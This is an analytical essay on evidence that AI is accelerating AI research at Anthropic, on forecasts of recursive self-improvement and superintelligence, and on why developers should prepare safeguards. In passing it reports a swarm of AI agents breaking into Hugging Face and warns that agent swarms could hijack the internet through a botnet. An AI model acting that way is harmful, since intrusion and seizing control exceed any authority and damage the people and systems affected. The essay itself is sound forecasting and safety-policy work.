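The best outside evidence on the size of the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for the eleven weeks ending 29 October. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

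Anthropic gave METR most of the data it asked for, and Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of that data. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, and figures for training compute, headcount and spending on running agents. METR also saw counts of code, staff surveys, internal documents about research that AI had done by itself, and records crediting progress to particular employees. It interviewed about fifteen key staff, though some especially sensitive subjects were off limits. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, and The Indian Express reports their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

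METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The METR staff on the project disagreed among themselves, though most held this view. They had started out thinking that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power.

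The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. The system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

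The interval understates the uncertainty because the estimate also depends on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the Anthropic figure could be more reliable. These explanations have very different implications for the argument, and the public data don't settle which is right.

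METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this guess was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting people rather than contributing entirely by itself, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

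The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

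Other surveys support that caution. In a survey METR (2026) reported in May, participants said that AI made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. The same month, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain, taken literally, would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and having staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes such a gain as very unlikely for Mythos Preview.

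METR found no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, even in compute for experiments, but it was not confident of this because its view had changed several times as new information came in. It also gave reasons why it might have overestimated or underestimated the acceleration. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the doubling may be partly an illusion, and the index consists largely of tasks with checkable answers, so the doubling may not extend to messier work. The acceleration could also be greater than METR estimated, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated the models' practical effects.

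Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

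Anthropic's earlier public account may have understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be above it. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on both versions, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

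### From a doubled pace to 2027

The day after METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace was much more significant than it sounded. She judged that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. She took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from the premise that AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. That progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. Compute has not been growing any faster than before, so software must account for the whole speed-up. If software used to supply between half and two thirds of progress, it must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

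She then assumes that labour and compute for experiments are about equally important in finding software improvements. Under the square-root rule, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times. Finally, she assumes that ideas get harder to find, so holding the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months at that pace, she thinks the necessary gain may be around tenfold, as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten days to work for each day that passed. Hiring could hardly have achieved this, because ten people who have to coordinate get less than ten times as much done as one.

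The result is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported, and Cotra counts this as some support. But METR doesn't put much weight on the polls, so the match is limited evidence. Her estimate is also very sensitive to its first number. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same method gives about a threefold gain in labour, which is still big but far below tenfold. That is before she adjusts for harder ideas, and the gain would be smaller if part of the acceleration has other causes.

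To arrive at a date of 2027, Cotra adds that the gain compounds, because better models speed up the researchers further, who then produce still better models sooner. She says this leads to superintelligence within a year on what she calls a naive extrapolation.

Her assumption about computing power makes this last step harder. If labour and compute are equally important, a modest overall acceleration implies a very large gain in labour today. But doubling the pace of software progress again would then take another fourfold gain in labour, plus whatever is needed to offset new ideas getting harder to find. In the simple model, r has to exceed 2 in this case. This doesn't refute Cotra, because AI labour may well grow fourfold quickly, and smarter models may choose experiments that use less compute. But while a doubled pace is evidence of how much AI helps now, by itself it is only weak evidence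 that the help will compound.

The AI Futures Project reached similar dates by several routes. In its *AI 2027* scenario, a fictional company's AI replaces its best programmers in early 2027 and its best researchers later that year, with superintelligence following around the end of the year. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is five months ahead of the scenario. They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

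| Method | Main assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend in "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) | The recent pace continues, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | The reports are accurate and the gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Work keeps moving to higher levels of automation as it has recently | Late 2027 |
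| Relating AI's help with research to capability scores | Each extra point brings a larger proportional gain than the last | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | Better software can sustain the loop without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

After weighing these, all the forecasters settled on 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

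The first row of the table is more persuasive than the dates from Cotra's argument or Davidson's model because it doesn't depend on compounding. The group still arrives at 2027 if the recent pace continues. But that estimate assumes research taste will improve in step with scores on checkable tasks, and METR's tests of hard-to-check work give little support for that.

The methods also agree partly because they share evidence. Most of them use data from Anthropic, and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other source. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. When a measurement this uncertain conflicts so badly with a model, sensible forecasters would both revise the model somewhat and doubt the measurement somewhat. Counting only the simulations that match 1.7 treats the measurement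 as correct. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.24, barely more than the 1.2 that the group tried as a value for May. That run, which required both 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, already gave later dates than the run that required only the 1.7.

### Evidence for a slower loop

OpenAI's figures from November suggest that not every leading company looks like Anthropic. Since August 2025, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its own index. That is only about 17% above Epoch's figure of 14 for the industry, though the two indices may not match exactly. If OpenAI's heavy use of agents were enough to double the pace of progress, the gain should have been larger.

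An average over more than a year could hide a recent jump. If OpenAI had progressed at 14 points a year until the middle of August 2026 and at 28 since then, its average over fourteen months would also be about 16.4. The figures therefore fit a doubling that began very recently, but not a year-long doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic.

Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real, but he grants that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The case for a continuing acceleration relies on the internal models that METR added. They are the most recent evidence, but there are only a few of them, and outsiders can't test them.

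There are also other explanations for faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models were an advance in method that came before AI was doing much of the research. They explain Anthropic's recent acceleration less well, because companies introduced them in 2024, during METR's baseline period. But the earlier acceleration shows that progress can speed up for a while for reasons unrelated to a feedback loop.

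METR's account raises the same problem. Scores have been rising faster since October 2025, when Anthropic's models were much weaker research assistants than they are now, and METR thinks other causes mattered a lot at first. For AI to account for 80% of the acceleration a year later, those causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew, leaving the overall pace at about double. This could easily have happened, for example if the gains from a one-off improvement in training ended during the spring. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that it did, so readers are least able to check the most important step in the argument.

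Experts were surprised as well. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He takes this as a sign that people had underestimated the pace all along. The surprise is also a reason to want a second measurement before moving a forecast by a year or more.

On present evidence, AI seems likely to be making Anthropic's progress noticeably faster, and it has quite possibly come close to doubling the pace. This speed-up could compound until it produces a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A developer has to take that possibility seriously, but the public evidence doesn't make it clearly the most likely outcome.

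### What would tell the two views apart

The two views imply different paces for Anthropic over the next year. If AI's help compounds, the company should reach three or four times its old rate without its computing power growing any faster. If the gain was a one-off, the pace should fall back as the easier improvements run out. A pace that stays at double would be harder to interpret. On Cotra's account, even sustaining that pace would take a steadily growing amount of AI labour, but causes unrelated to AI could also produce it. The confidence interval from a full year of data runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it will take several more models to distinguish a rate of 2 from a rate of 3.

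Data from a second company would help more than another few months of data from Anthropic. OpenAI's models are about as capable as Anthropic's, and its staff use them at least as eagerly as anyone. If OpenAI's index is still rising at about 16 points a year in mid-2027, then much of the doubling in Anthropic's pace is probably due to something specific to Anthropic or its benchmarks. If OpenAI's pace also doubles, it will be much harder to attribute the effect to one company's slow start.

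Companies could detect a shortage of computing power by looking at the queues for it. If researchers can produce ten times as many ideas for experiments but run only twice as many, they have hit the limit that Amdahl's law describes. Managers would see agents sitting idle, or see the value of each extra agent fall while the value of each extra chip rose. METR found no sign of a significant shortage, but if Davidson is right that one may still come later, it should appear as AI labour keeps growing.

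Companies could also test AI's contribution directly by randomly assigning some research teams to work for a month with models from a year earlier, then comparing what those teams achieved with what the rest did. Because an employer can assign the teams, it would avoid METR's trouble with developers who did not want to work without AI. The company would lose some research time, but its estimate wouldn't depend on employees guessing their own productivity.

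Research taste is harder to measure but matters more to the timelines. If models start to produce evaluation designs that METR's staff would use, or choose experiments as well as a company's senior researchers do, people are no longer the slowest part of the research loop. Faster progress outside the companies would also be evidence of a speedup. In another METR note, from August 2026, Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records, which Anthropic can't redact, to look for signs that language models had raised the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

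McCandlish has promised an analysis from Anthropic of how fast its AI is progressing. To help show whether progress is compounding, the analysis would need to include how long each successive improvement of the same size took and how much staff and computing power grew over the same period.

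## What the companies say about timing, and how far to believe them

Outsiders can't see most of the data on how much AI is speeding up AI research, so many of them rely on what people with access say. Executives at AI companies often talk about dates, but they aren't always forecasting. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a goal. Google co-founder Sergey Brin was describing present work when he said Gemini models were helping to build the next Gemini. Amodei was giving a warning when he wrote that a swarm of AI agents could soon do enormous damage.

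Forecasts, goals and warnings commit the speaker to different things. If someone forecasts AGI by 2027 and it doesn't arrive, the forecast was wrong. A company that misses a goal has failed to do what it tried to do, but it hasn't made a false prediction. A warning can be justified even when the speaker thinks the bad outcome is unlikely, just as a doctor can have good reason to test for cancer in a patient who probably doesn't have it.

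### Forecasts and goals

Anthropic has published one of the earliest dates. In March 2025, after the White House asked for advice on its AI plans, Anthropic announced its reply by writing "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the reply itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which gives the earliest plausible date rather than the expected one. Anyone who read only the announcement would think Anthropic had made a much stronger claim to the government than it had.

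Amodei's own wording is closer to the weak version. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote in January that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", but also "considerably further out". He saw a strong chance that it would come very soon but gave no probability. He presented the estimate as a repeat of the one he had given in 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*. When a phrase like "one to two years away" is repeated, the date it refers to can shift more than a year later.

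Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, gave a later date in May 2026. He still broadly expected AGI around 2030, but now thought 2029 was possible. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* also reports that he had said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He admitted choosing "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments and economists take the subject more seriously. That is a decent motive, but listeners should therefore give more weight to his dates than to his choice of words.

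The shortest timelines come from individuals speaking for themselves. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* reports that in November he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continued at its current pace. By superintelligence he meant AI powerful enough to overthrow a government. UNIAN's *Доведеться жити на виплати* reports that Tao Lin, who works on safety at Anthropic, thinks superhuman AI could arrive within 15 months. Christiano's forecast is more useful than most because it has a milestone, a deadline, a probability and a condition. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027, that will be only weak evidence against his forecast, since he thought that outcome was more likely.

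Gladstone AI, a consultancy, interviewed staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a report published in October. Most interviewees thought recursive self-improvement could begin within three to twelve months, or between January and October 2027.

The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, a June 2026 story from the news agency AFP, describes OpenAI as both predicting an automated researcher by March 2028 and treating it as a goal. It would be a mistake to read that date as OpenAI's median forecast, because companies set targets partly to direct money and staff, and may choose a date they have only a modest chance of meeting. The target is still some evidence about timing, since OpenAI would be unlikely to organise its research around something it thought hopeless.

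Some people who know these companies well expect slower progress. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence however large they get. If he is right, the trend Anthropic and OpenAI are extending will not get them to that level. He has since founded a company to pursue a different approach, so he has a commercial interest in the question too.

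### What Google says it is already doing

In October 2026 Google released a video conversation about its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. In the video, Brin said the company was starting to step onto the treadmill of recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌布林重磅发声：AI正开始“自己造自己”* (2026). He described researchers and the model working together on the next version.

In its safety report on the same model, however, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and rated the risk of one as low for now, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). It based this on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's working code, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April, and people had to edit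 the rest. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

Google DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and 0.118 points a month afterwards. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power rather than help from AI.

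Brin could still be right, since a feedback loop might begin well before anyone could measure it. But he was promoting a product, and rapid improvement appeals to customers, investors and recruits. The staff who write safety reports have the opposite incentive, because a finding of rapid acceleration might require the company to add safeguards. METR judged that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report also understated the company's acceleration. So publicity may well exaggerate the speed of progress while safety reports understate it.

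Google DeepMind made a stronger claim on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom it calls the company's chief, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's progress. The newspaper defines the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. By that definition, any AI company whose programmers use a good coding assistant has already begun recursive self-improvement. In May, Hassabis had called nearly the same thing "soft self-improvement" when he said that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. The argument for short timelines depends on a loop that needs little human work, but Google's own figures from October show people doing a lot of that work.

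### Warnings, and how the language changed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. METR's assessment later gave some support to this claim about the present. Amodei also worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In July, a less capable swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

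That warning will be hard to judge when the period ends in September 2027. A working internet won't prove him wrong, because agents might have the ability and never use it, or companies might add safeguards because of warnings like his.

Other warnings are too vague to score. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November, "Superintelligence is arriving." In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he adds that what people do over the next year will have great consequences, but he gives no date or probability for superintelligence. He was implicitly reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's still unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help.

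Executives used to talk about transformative AI as a matter for the next decade. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders thought it conceivable that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years, and they proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. By March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI in about two years. In June 2026 Anthropic called AI that builds its successors with little human help plausible but uncertain, while OpenAI named a month for it. By that autumn Amodei and Brin both said that self-improvement had started.

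Part of this change reflects real progress, part comes from the looser meaning of "self-improvement", and part is just the passage of time. A person who said "ten years" in 2023 and "three years" in 2026 has moved the date from 2033 to 2029. That is a substantial change of four years, and the other three years of the difference are the time that passed between the two predictions.

### Forecasts that have come due

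The best-known forecast whose deadline has passed is Amodei's prediction about code. In March 2025 he said, without specifying whose code he meant, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code against Anthropic's own code, the reading most favourable to him. A little over seven months after the forecast, the post estimated that AI wrote around half of the code the company merged, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. Amodei had by then told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it held on many teams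 but not uniformly.

Anthropic put the share at more than 80% in May 2026, fourteen months after Amodei's forecast. If that means less than 90%, the forecast had still not come true after more than twice his outer limit of six months. Google DeepMind was at just over 75% after a year and a half. His claim about the twelfth month is harder to fault because he said only that it "may" happen. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returned to the forecast after exactly a year. The blogger had saved it expecting to laugh at it, but concluded that Amodei was wrong mainly in being too facile.

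Redwood Research also worked out roughly how much credit a sceptic deserved. Redwood reads Amodei as giving about a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months, which leaves 35% for what happened. A sceptic who had given that outcome 70% would have assigned it twice the probability Amodei did, which forecasters call a gain of one bit. Redwood puts the gain a little higher. One bit is a modest win, and it would take many of them to show that Amodei is a bad forecaster. Redwood is more critical of his behaviour afterwards, since he called the prediction true without clearly taking it back. It also worries that Anthropic will be just as slow to admit a mistake about powerful AI.

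That larger forecast runs to early 2027, so Anthropic could still be right, but the public evidence at the end of November 2026 makes it look unlikely. Anthropic's definition requires Nobel-level ability across most disciplines, and the models may be close to that in mathematics. But the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner describes AI's abilities as "spiky" in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, and says that models can still lack common sense. Powerful AI would also have to work alone for days or weeks, and in October OpenAI's unaided agents still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours. In its reply to the White House, Anthropic said that powerful AI "could" come as soon as 2026. That version is almost impossible to prove wrong, because it also allows for arrival in 2040.

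Amodei's record looks better next to everyone else's. Todd (2026) scored forecasts of the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

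Some of the errors on the slow side were large:

- Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.
- Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July.
- Todd himself expected 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 94% by September.

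Some forecasters did better. In an Epoch AI survey of forecasts for the end of 2025, the median respondent expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a math benchmark, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on a test of computer use. So people who follow benchmarks closely can predict scores fairly well a year ahead, though with some tendency to guess low.

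Todd's comparison is mostly about test scores and revenue. Forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now were right. So the evidence supports trusting company leaders somewhat on how quickly models will improve over the next year. It is much less useful for judging when AI will transform an economy, because no date forecast for that has arrived yet.

### Money, regulation and who gets hired

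Both OpenAI and Anthropic need a lot of money, and a company is worth more if investors think its product will soon do most skilled work. In early June 2026, as their warnings were getting stronger, both announced they had filed preliminary papers for a stock listing. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, told AFP that their talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing". Anthropic went public in November. Shortly before, Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan* valued the offering at $1.45 trillion. OpenAI is now likely to wait until 2027, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

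David Sacks, a technology investor who was the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring about regulation that would push its competitors aside. LeCun has argued much the same. Activists in the Stop AI movement, by contrast, regard the companies' safety promises as empty.

These suspicions are reasonable, but together they can explain anything a company says about timing. A skeptic can dismiss the claim that AI is nearly here as an attempt to sell shares if the company calls AI wonderful, or as lobbying if it calls AI dangerous. Listeners should give a statement less weight when the speaker has a motive and might make it even if it were false, but the motive doesn't show that the statement is false.

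Selection is a more serious problem because it doesn't require anybody to be dishonest. People who think transformative AI is close are more likely to found or join a company that builds it. Suppose one AI researcher in ten holds this view, and those who do are nine times as likely to join a leading company as those who don't. Half of the company's researchers will then have believed in short timelines before they saw any internal data. A journalist who interviews them may mistake their conviction for inside knowledge.

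Amodei's own history fits this. In 2007, as a doctoral student, he told a friend that the Singularity (the point at which AI surpasses the human brain) would arrive by 2040, according to a New York Times report that the Daily Caller News Foundation summarises. He had no company or product to promote then, which is good evidence that he is sincere, but it also means he held a version of the belief long before he could have based it on Claude. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, reports that people inside Anthropic now believe superintelligent AI will arrive soon. Some of them surely came to believe it at work, but nobody has published figures on how many.

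### Reasons to listen anyway

Company staff use new models for weeks or months before the public can. An employee who has tried next spring's model knows something about next spring, but not much about 2030. This short-term advantage may partly explain why company leaders did well on Todd's eighteen-month test.

Companies also say things that could cost them money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He published it in November, the month Anthropic's shares began trading. A speed limit at the frontier would bind the leading companies before anyone else. Sacks could reply that a leader benefits from any rule that preserves the current ranking, but his charge fits rules that impose heavy paperwork on small firms much better.

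How far to believe a claim also depends on where it appears. Redwood Research gives little weight to Amodei's remarks in interviews but believes precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because the company has more ways of catching falsehoods there. By the same reasoning, claims in a share prospectus deserve more weight, since investors can sue if they are false.

Many people are persuaded by the reply that outsiders have moved in the same direction. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade to work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* attributes the wider change of mood largely to Claude Opus 4.5, a model that could finish substantial programming projects by itself. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his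 work on neural networks, used to say that AI might surpass people within ten years. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) reports that in November he told an interviewer that he was now hearing an estimate of 18 months from Christiano, and that this was "terrifying".

These claims are less independent than they look. Christiano's one-in-three estimate relies partly on METR's study of Anthropic and partly on recent mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hinton passed on Christiano's estimate, then went to Dublin to brief the leaders of the European Union. A prime minister who had already read about METR's findings could have mistaken the same evidence for a second reason to worry.

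Karpathy's reversal is better evidence, because he tried the tools himself. But he changed his mind about whether agents were useful for programming, which is a very different question from when AGI will arrive. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, points out that moods about AI have swung wildly since 2021, partly for reasons unrelated to the technology. He had planned a video about why experts' timelines were getting longer, but the mood reversed before he could publish it.

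### How much one announcement should change a listener's mind

Suppose a listener thinks it 20% likely that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive within two years. An AI company then announces that one will. The listener guesses that the company would say this 90% of the time if it were true. Because of the company's motives and the people it hires, he thinks it would also say so 60% of the time if it were false.

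Out of 100 such cases, the claim is true in 20, and the company makes the announcement in 18 of those. It is false in the other 80, and the company still makes the announcement in 48 of them. So 18 of the 66 announcements are true, and the listener should now give the claim a probability of about 27%, up modestly from 20% before the announcement.

The result depends mainly on the 60%. If he thought the company would make the announcement only 30% of the time when it was false, his belief would rise to 43%. At 90%, it would stay at 20%, because the company would be equally likely to make the announcement whether or not it was true. The disagreement between people who cite Todd's scorecard and people who agree with Sacks is largely about this number. A hedged statement should change his belief even less. If a company would say that AGI "could" arrive within two years 95% of the time when that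 is true and 90% of the time when it is false, hearing it would raise his belief from 20% to only 21%.

He would learn more from a company's silence. In the original example, the company stays silent in 2 of the 20 true cases and 32 of the 80 false ones, so silence would lower his belief from 20% to about 6%. People rarely notice when announcements are missing, but they could learn a lot if a leading company stopped talking about short timelines. For the same reason, Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration deserves more weight than Brin's remark, though less than it would if companies had no incentive to find little in their safety reports.

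If a second company made the same announcement independently, the listener's 27% would rise to 36%. But the companies read the same papers, hire from the same pool and watch one another's results, so his estimate should rise by less than that.

### What forecasters outside the companies expect

Surveys and forecasting sites mostly give later dates than the companies do, but their questions are also about different things. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, and AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences.

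| Who and when | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI, at Nobel level in most disciplines and able to work alone for days or weeks | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | AI that builds its successors with little human help (a goal) | By March 2028 |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a few set tests, including an exam and a video game | August 2028 |
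| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, which must pass harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

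The two AI Impacts dates show how much wording matters. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the median answers are 69 years apart, so the researchers can't have had a precise date in mind. The gap between the two Metaculus dates makes more sense, because the later milestone is harder. It also requires a robot to assemble a model car, while Anthropic's powerful AI needs no body of its own.

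The Forecasting Research Institute sets a very high bar for AGI. An AI that ran all the research at Anthropic but was a mediocre divorce lawyer would not meet it. The 2050 median also assumes that most of the panel would agree AGI had arrived before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80%. So the experts give AGI very roughly a 40% chance by 2050, half of that 80%, and their unconditional median is later.

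Even so, different definitions of AGI can't explain the whole gap, because people also disagree about what AI will do to the world. Tao Lin of Anthropic expects that almost everyone will eventually be unable to find work, though he thinks a shortage of robots and infrastructure will delay this until well after superhuman AI arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario of rapid AI progress, as UNIAN describes it, the share of Americans in the labour force falls from 62% to 55% by 2050.

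The outside groups also have a poor record. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the proof holds, the researchers' median was nearly three decades too late, and they could easily be too slow on AGI as well. They could still be right about jobs where the work can't be checked the way a proof can, since AI's improvement has been least clear there.

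A company's date is therefore best read as the early end of a range. Todd's rule is to multiply the time a company forecasts by between one and three. In June 2026, OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher was 21 months away, so the rule would put it between March 2028 and September 2031. The rule comes from claims about the next few months, and nobody has tested it on a goal or on anything this distant. But even September 2031 would be a short timeline.

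## Why believing in short timelines would oblige a developer to prepare

A company can believe that transformative AI is a few years away without concluding that it has to do anything about it. To get from the belief to a duty, we also need a claim about what the company owes to other people. There are three main arguments:

- The argument from lead time. Some safeguards take years to build and would prevent serious harm, and transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within those years. So the company should start on them now, even if it thinks arrival will probably come later.
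- The argument from causing the risk. Whoever creates a danger for other people owes them more than a bystander does. AI companies are creating such a danger, and preparation would reduce it. So they owe that preparation, even when it costs them money.
- The argument from candour. A company that uses short timelines to raise money or recruit either believes them or doesn't. If it does, it should also use them when it plans its safeguards. If it doesn't, it is misleading its investors and staff.

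### Safeguards that take years

Suppose a company wants to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The company's security staff think the work will take 24 months. Its forecasters give transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving before month 24 and a 10% chance between months 24 and 36.

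| Arrival | Probability | If the programme starts now | If it starts in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before month 24 | 20% | Unfinished | Unfinished |
| Months 24 to 36 | 10% | Finished | Unfinished |
| After month 36, or never | 70% | Finished | Finished |

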